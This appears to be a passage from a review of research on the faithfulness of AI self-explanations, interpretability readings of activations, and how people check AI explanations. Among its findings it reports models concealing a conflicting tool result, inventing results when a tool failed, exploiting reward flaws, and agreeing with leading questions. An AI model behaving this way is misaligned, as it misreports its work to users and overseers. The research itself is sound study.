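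With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Without the altered step, the model's accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so the trace affected the answer more on tasks where the model was less accurate.

The kind of alteration could have explained this, because at first Jia and Mu changed numbers only in the school mathematics. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False claims inserted into school mathematics caused an error in only 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic caused one in 64.5%, so difficulty seems to be the main factor.

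On an easy question, the model can apparently work out the answer from the question itself, whatever the trace contains, so even a correct trace may reveal little about where the answer came from. The model relies more on what it has already written when the question is hard. This makes the trace more informative, but also makes a mistake in it more likely to reach the answer. Another possible explanation for the hard cases is that the model couldn't recognise the mistake. A model trained specifically on reasoning passed on fewer errors. All three models in the study were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

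In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, many of them much larger, by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a medical question less than 2% of the time, and changed GPT-5.4's judgment of whether a film review was positive or negative 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative.

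That conclusion is premature, because reasoning often repeats itself. Removing one of several sentences that make the same point may change nothing, even if the model relies on them together. In the study, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

The study's best result also looks doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its verdict on a film review 88% of the time when a sentence of its reasoning was missing, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when o4-mini received only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original verdict just 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would match the original about half the time, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

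GPT-OSS-120B's results show how little one faithfulness score reveals about another. The model came second of twelve in Young's hint test, with 84.9%, but removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its verdict on film reviews only 0.3% of the time. These results are compatible because a model can mention a hint that influenced it and also write reasoning in which no single sentence is needed. A supplier who advertises a model as "85% faithful" would therefore have to say which test produced that figure.

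### Asking what would have changed the answer

The officer could ask a more precise question, such as "What is the smallest change to the file that would have led you to approve the grant?" The officer can easily test the answer by making that change and running the model again. Researchers call such an answer a self-generated counterfactual.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the others, they used up to four facts to predict house prices and heart disease. The researchers had each model answer for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

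When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than needed. To push a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often set its size and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to the maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually gave one that was too small to work. In the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. On average, the models found the exact smallest change 3% of the time without being asked for it and 15% of the time when asked.

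When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of the changes that had failed also failed with every rewording, so chance doesn't explain the failures. The model's predictions were mostly stable, but it couldn't identify where they would switch.

Larger models may explain themselves better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit short texts so that the model's own classification of each text would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to work. So a request that makes an explanation look more sensible can also make it less faithful.

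Anyone who tests such an answer should start a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's new answer depends strongly on whether its original answer and the request for a change are still in the conversation.

In the grant case, the model might reply that it would have approved the grant if the application had arrived by 31 March. This is wrong as an account of the model's behaviour, because the application did arrive by then and the model still refused. The model would probably have approved the grant if the date of the inspection had been removed. The reply is still useful, because an officer who looks up the date of arrival will find the mistake.

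### From short questions to whole letters

Nearly all these experiments use questions with a single short answer, so researchers can see at once whether it has changed. A letter contains hundreds of choices, and a trace can mention only a few of them. If the officer asks why the letter apologises at such length, the model will probably point to the resident's disappointment, because it can infer that from the file. The file contains nothing about the training that made long apologies common. If the officer asks why the right of appeal is missing, the model may reply that it was keeping the letter short, although it may never have considered mentioning appeals.

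It is also unclear whether the date counts as an easy or a hard question. Copying a date is usually easy for a model, so Jia and Mu's results suggest that it would often ignore a wrong date in the trace and take the right one from the file. But Jia and Mu inserted errors into reasoning that had led to a correct answer. When a model misreads a date on its own, whatever caused the misreading is still there when it writes the letter, and it may be less likely to notice the mistake.

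Karvonen and colleagues come closer to the officer's situation, because they investigated unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user's request included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. In another case, 26 of a model's 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

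These causes came from experiments run by another model, not from asking the model that had made the mistake. The other model proposed possible causes and tested them by making 5 to 15 changes to the request and collecting 30 responses to each version. Each investigation cost one or two dollars.

Training might make the experiments unnecessary. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) reports that training models on one-word explanations that were likely to be correct made their self-explanations more faithful, though only for classification tasks. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed results with freer explanations. The trained explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation that names a precise cause is more convincing,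 but the officer can't tell from the wording whether anyone has tested it.

### What the officer can do with the reply

The reply about the grant mixes statements about the file with statements about what the model did. The officer can't check whether the model "compared the date on the application form with the policy", but they can open the form and see that it gives 3 March. The model's account of what it did is false, but it refers to the right document to check.

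It is better for the officer to ask the model to quote the passage that gives the date of the application, or to make the best case that the refusal is wrong, than to ask why it wrote what it did. Either answer is a justification that the officer can check against the file, whatever caused the original mistake. Sarkar similarly recommends that the software first state that the model can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against what the model wrote. Sarkar also counts links to sources as true explanations, because they rely on something outside the model. That is too generous when the model writes the links itself, so the officer still has to open them.

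The officer should be careful with leading questions. If they ask "Didn't you confuse the application with the inspection?", the model will probably agree and apologise. In this case the suggestion is correct, but the model might also have agreed with a wrong one, just as the models in Young's experiments switched to a wrong answer because a professor supposedly believed it.

The suggestion is still worth testing. Whoever maintains the software can change the heading in the inspection report from "Date" to "Date of inspection" and count the wrong dates in 30 letters from each version. If the new heading prevents most of the wrong dates, the city can correct its inspectors' form.

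## Reading the model's internal states

Someone could examine the model's activations from when it wrote the letter instead of asking it why it refused the grant. Whoever runs the model can record these activations at every token, but they are long lists of numbers, and nobody can recognize a concept like "inspection report" in them just by looking.

### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers have long tried to interpret the numbers a model computes internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on individual neurons, the units that each compute one number. Some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many researchers think that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that concepts therefore share neurons.

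A sparse autoencoder is an additional network designed to separate them. It learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few patterns, which researchers call features, from a large set. The features have no names, so a person or a model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "Texas".

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and finally to the next word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". The graph was only a hypothesis until the researchers replaced this feature with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento".

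An officer would struggle to use such a graph to investigate the wrong date. The labels are guesses, and a label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. The graph also describes a substitute network, which researchers train to imitate the original because its parts are easier to see. Anthropic's early graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the grant file is far longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone draw the graphs for some open models, but people still have to interpret them.

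### From numbers to English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptions explanations. "Readings" is a safer word, because people disagree about how much the descriptions explain.

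The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activation at one token. For the main tests, the researchers used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Give the activation to the verbaliser in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a reading of up to about 500 tokens.
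3. Give only the reading to the reconstructor, which produces its own list of numbers.
4. Measure how far this list is from the original activation.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to come closer next time, and adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for readings that lead to a closer match.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the reading and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's list, training tries to minimise the reconstruction error

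*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

In an invented example, guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and rebuilding from the readings gives 0.15, so the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The readings for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

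This goal doesn't require the readings to be in English, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text did become garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries of the text before each token. Another Claude model wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Later training penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of the summaries. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the readings or translated them into French, which lowered the score only slightly.

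### A rhyme, a reply in Russian and a wrong sum

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model had written any of that line, the reading of its internal states at the line break already contained several mentions of a rabbit.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reading, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

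The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that included no particular number. The model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the reading made odd answers more common. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

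The couplet raises the possibility that the network was already set to produce a refusal when it wrote the wrong date in the grant letter. The date came first and made "late" a reasonable continuation, but the word order alone doesn't show that the date caused the refusal. Nobody has tested this on such a letter.

The switch into Russian mentioned earlier also came from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation, references to Russian appeared in the readings before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the readings identified the right language well before the model wrote any of it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated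 into English but whose answers had not. When they searched the training data, they found such examples.

The arithmetic case is the closest to the grant letter. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple problem with a tool that runs code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's figure. The readings suggested that it had already worked out 491 while processing the question and later relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Deception also appeared in the readings, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

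The same could happen with an outdated upper limit for the grant, and nothing in the letter would show that the policy page gives a different figure. In the experiment, the model's own figure happened to be right.

Researchers might have found these causes without the readings. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in each case to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause suggested by the readings was among the first three guesses in 6 to 10 of 10 attempts, depending on the case and the model. The test may make guessing look too easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The models may also have known about the rhyme, since researchers had reported the same finding for Haiku 3.5 in 2025. Still, someone who needs ideas about what went wrong can get many of them from an ordinary chatbot.

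### How often the readings are wrong

Readings often contain false claims about the text the model was processing. The reading of the couplet, for example, quoted a line about someone wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude model check such claims, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* gives the resulting figures for Opus 4.6. The examples in the table are invented.

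| Kind of claim | Share that were true | Example for the grant letter |
|---|---|---|
| A theme | 64% | The text is about a housing grant |
| A named person, place or thing | 28% | The text mentions the Housing Appeals Board |
| A specific detail | 24% | The text says "received on 2 May" |

These figures are discouraging for the officer, whose question is about a date. False claims were usually at least related to the text, which makes them harder to notice than random nonsense. For instance, a reading of a passage about Korean historical records included a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

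The researchers also found that true claims were more likely to recur in the readings of neighbouring tokens, so they trust a claim more when it recurs. Deleting a true claim from a reading usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to determine whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse. One reading in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, from a much smaller model, contains the phrase "exerise combination to achieve a upper body exer-cise pattern".

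In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the readings by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the readings became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary reading wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The reading from the model trained for accuracy throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is safer but tells the reader less.

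*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation to rebuild the text the model was processing. A separate model then answers questions about the rebuilt text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. A reviewer could compare the rebuilt text with the file. But even an accurate copy would show only what information the activation contained, and the officer wants to know how the model used it.

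### Why a good score isn't enough

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training goal can't show whether a reading explains anything. Their example fits the apology in the grant letter. Suppose a reading describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from those words alone. The score would then hardly change if the claim about softening bad news were missing or false. A change in wording affects the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation or further from it, whether or not the new wording is true.

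They compare the reading to a witness's description of a suspect that is good enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up. The description doesn't show what the suspect did that night. To find out what an activation does, someone has to alter it and see whether the letter becomes blunter.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* shows that false readings can score well. The researchers trained one pair of networks in the usual way and another that started from deliberately false summaries. The usual pair scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68, but only 7.6% of the usual pair's claims and 0.7% of the other pair's were true. Both pairs tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

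Training removed text that didn't help with reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the sentence disappeared from the readings within 100 rounds of training. But a false statement can remain if it helps identify the activation. These results come from a small, older model. The readings for Opus 4.6 are much more accurate, but its score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models.

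Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend using readings to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means, as they did in their own cases. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are often unavailable when people need them most, for example when a model may be hiding a goal. The grant letter is an easier case because the city can change the file and run the model again.

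### Does a reading say why?

Karvonen and colleagues found that readings didn't help an AI agent predict a model's everyday behaviour. The agent saw a conversation and a proposed change to the user's request, and had to predict whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. It did no better with readings than with the conversation alone, and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The result held with three different AI models as the predictor. On a set of short conversations, it held even when the predictor received the readings for every token.

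The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the request and the behaviour, but among the changes that did affect the behaviour, they stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A reading of the grant letter might mention an inspection, a date and a late application. All three are in the file or the letter anyway, so this wouldn't show that the model had taken the date from the inspection report. The readings in this test came from two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, so readings for the strongest models might do better.

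Readings have been better at revealing things absent from the conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the rewards that developers use in training. This training led to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with readings and in less than 3% without them.

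Bazzani and Mossing's test with clerical tasks is more relevant to drafts. They asked Qwen3-8B to look up a fact, find a citation or check a status, but the tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases where the model regularly made something up and didn't say so. Some readings of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of readings of honest passages gave a similar signal. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

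A warning that the model had invented a citation would be very useful to a reviewer. But this kind of warning probably wouldn't catch the wrong date, because if the model has mixed up two dates, it may contain no sign that 14 April is false.

### Could the officer use this?

The officer first needs someone with access to the activations. If the city uses a company's model over the internet, it normally receives only text, so only the company can produce readings. If the city runs an open model on its own computers, a technician can record the activations. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained readers for several open models and a website where people can try them. For other models, someone would have to train a new pair of networks. For Gemma-3-27B, the main phase of training took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors.

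The amount of text is another problem. Suppose the letter has 300 words, or about 400 tokens. If each token has a reading of roughly 500 tokens, the readings for the whole letter would total 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the officer would need ten hours to read them. The file would add many more readings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a text of more than about ten thousand.

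The officer could ask for readings only at the tokens where the letter gives the date, but these may miss the mix-up if it happened earlier, while the network was processing the inspection report. Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over a stretch of up to 256 tokens and produce one reading per stretch, which would give two readings for the letter. Averaging can preserve information that runs through a whole passage, but it dilutes anything that appears at a single token. Another model could also search or summarise the full set of readings, but the officer would then depend on that model's judgement as well.

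Most officers would probably prefer to ask a question, such as "Which document did this date come from?" Researchers have trained models called activation oracles to answer questions about a model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often vague and that they confidently invent details when pressed. They can also answer by just paraphrasing nearby text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that an oracle can use details in the question to invent a convincing answer.

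Suppose the officer does get a reading: "Formal refusal of a housing grant. Mr Harris missed the deadline. Date taken from the inspection report." The officer can see at once that the theme is right. If Mr Harris isn't in the file, the claim about him is false, but the letter may still be correct, because the mistake may exist only in the reading. The officer cares about the last sentence, and they can't confirm it from the file. The inspection report does contain 14 April, so a correct reading and a lucky guess would look the same. The claim would be somewhat more credible if neighbouring readings repeated it, although researchers have tested that rule only on claims about the text.

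Some readings could also cause false alarms. They can include traits that the model has inferred about a person, such as gender or occupation. If a reading of the refusal includes the resident's nationality, the officer may suspect discrimination, but the reading alone wouldn't show that nationality affected the decision. To find out, the city could change the details that suggest nationality and compare many new drafts with the old ones.

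None of these studies tested whether readings help people without technical training to review a draft. Language models did most of the judging. Two of the researchers behind Anthropic's method graded 186 readings by hand, but only to check whether a model was grading them correctly. Šekrst and Geld worry that fluent English will lead policymakers and other non-specialists to mistake a reading for a true report of the model's reasons. The fear is reasonable, but they didn't test it on readers either.

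## What non-technical reviewers do with explanations

Experiments on people without technical training have tested explanations that are simpler than readings of activations, such as written reasons and links to sources. Most use short questions with one right answer, because that makes mistakes easy to count. Two are closer to reviewing a draft. The explanations are mostly justifications.

### Reasons and sources

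Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a made-up AI system whose text came from ChatGPT. The answer was right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of reasons, and came with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

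The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without reasons or sources, people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so the changes in agreement matter more than the levels. On average, reasons raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 7 when it was wrong. Reasons made people rely on Theta more, but hardly helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8.

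Sources helped only modestly, partly because few people opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Those who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24% of the time. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so the links themselves may explain only part of this difference.

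People may check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people worked with ChatGPT and described their thoughts to a researcher over video. They opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the large experiment. An officer reviewing a pile of letters alone is probably more like the participants in the large experiment.

Participants also relied less on Theta when it contradicted itself, as it did in three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and the three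 questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, other studies have found that people also rely less on wrong answers when they can see how uncertain the model is.

Whether software should show sources alone or add reasons depends on how often the AI is right. If people behave as they did in the table, sources alone lead to more correct answers only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would answer correctly about 74% of the time with sources and reasons, and 69% with sources alone. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, when an officer who accepts a wrong date may deny someone a grant and looking up a correct date that they doubted takes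 only a minute.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

An earlier experiment found that reasons can mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on the older model GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages and wrote a verdict with reasons. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The participants worked in five groups of 16, each with a different kind of help. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly.

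| What participants saw with the claim | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| The passages, the verdict and the reasons | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's reasons for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people did about equally well with the passages and with ChatGPT's explanations, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when an explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help at all. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim, and adding the passages didn't significantly reduce this problem.

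When participants who had only ChatGPT's explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One jokingly worded claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Participants who also had the passages mostly caught ChatGPT's mistakes by reading them.

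Showing people ChatGPT's reasons both for and against a claim made them less likely to accept its mistakes, but also less likely to benefit when it was right. Readers had to decide which argument was better, and a model can argue well for the wrong side. ChatGPT's argument for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre just repeated that he ranks third for career wins. Its argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but readers couldn't tell from the wording which number was right.

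Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested both sides of the argument on harder material. They showed high-school graduates answers to problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most participants couldn't solve the problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each kind of explanation had 25 participants.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
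|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only reasons for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw reasons for and against. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

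Explanations can help people accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When the AI was right, they agreed with it 89.2% of the time if they saw its explanation and 62.5% if they saw only its answer. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, while people who saw its explanations were right on 72.5%.

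The kind of question may explain the difference. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Kim's participants couldn't work out the population of Brazil from the question. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. The grant officer is more like someone taking the LSAT, because the officer has the file to check against. But unlike a test-taker, who knows which question to answer, the officer first has to suspect that the date might be wrong.

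### Layouts people like

The layout of an explanation may also affect whether people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them solutions to short arithmetic, logic and general knowledge puzzles. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, in six formats. In the part about errors, each participant received one puzzle with a solution in every format. Some solutions contained a seeded error, a mistake the researchers had inserted to see whether people would find it. Marking a correct solution as wrong counted as a false alarm.

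| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred by | False alarms | Errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | The reasoning in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller questions with answers | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Self-Consistency | One of five attempts, with the share that agreed | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | A solution written without a request for steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
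| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, followed by the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then applied to the puzzle | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but participants located far fewer errors in it than in the plain steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured reasoning but are better at checking simpler reasoning.

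The evidence for that is mixed. Plan-and-Solve was more popular than the plain steps, by 13 people to 11. In the part about errors, each participant judged each format only once, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent about 2 and 5 people out of 26, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance. But Least-to-Most is also highly structured, and people located 90.5% of the errors in it, so structure alone can't be the problem.

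The researchers also placed the errors unevenly. Only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts had errors in the general-knowledge puzzles, so their results are hard to compare with those of the other formats. Plain steps and Plan-and-Solve can still be compared with each other, because both had errors only in arithmetic and logic. But the researchers had to insert the errors into each format separately, and some may have been easier to see than others.

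The puzzles were much easier to review than a letter. The solutions averaged about four steps, while a real reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. Participants also saw the same puzzle six times, so anyone who had worked out the answer could use it to check the remaining solutions.

### Marking likely errors and omissions

Highlights show a reviewer where to look but give no reasons for the text. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which research staff at the consulting firm Accenture used ChatGPT drafts to write two summaries of company profiles. The 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*) had 70 hours, could consult any source and could use as much of the drafts as they liked. This task is much closer to an officer's work than answering trivia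 questions.

One group saw the drafts without highlights. A second group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple highlights on text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt or other sources.

The group without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than the groups with highlights. It noticed only 17% of the omissions. The group with orange and blue highlights noticed 54% and didn't take significantly longer. The group that also had purple highlights noticed 48% and took 43% longer than the group without highlights on one summary and 61% longer on the other. Marking text as probably correct apparently slowed reviewers down and brought no benefit.

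These results are encouraging, but the highlighting tool didn't exist. The researchers placed the highlights using a mixture of software and human work, so the highlights may have been more accurate than a real product's. The researchers also left some deliberate errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report separately how many of these errors people found. That figure matters because a reviewer who trusts the highlights may skim everything else. People also missed about half of the omissions, even with a list of them below the draft.

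The list would help with the grant letter only if the city's prompt to the model mentioned the right of appeal. The tool compared the draft with the prompt, so it couldn't show that something was missing from both.

Participants often stayed close to ChatGPT's draft, with summaries 60% to 80% identical to it. MIT Sloan Management Review takes this as a sign that the draft influenced them too much, but people also keep text because it is good enough and keeping it saves time.

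All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline suggests that people are overconfident about finding errors. This may be true, but the similar answers don't show it. They do suggest that highlights can improve a summary without teaching people to find errors on their own.

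### Having to write a reason

Another way to slow people down is to make them explain their own decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short study proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to it. Four suggestions were sound. The researchers had instructed the model to make the other four flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

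| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to write reasons therefore became more selective, not just more suspicious. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't produce this effect by itself. In a third group of 62 students, who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so, and about the same share accepted all eight when they had to click eight times.

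Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes when they wrote reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Tao and colleagues concede that the extra time may have helped by itself, or that being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Suspicion is a less likely explanation, because students asked for reasons accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions.

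Many students gave thin reasons. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected a bad suggestion without finding what was wrong with it. When students turned down the invented theory, the most common reason was that it contradicted or didn't fit their argument. Only 14 mentioned that it might be false. A student who rejects an invented theory because it doesn't fit their argument may accept the next one if it supports the proposal.

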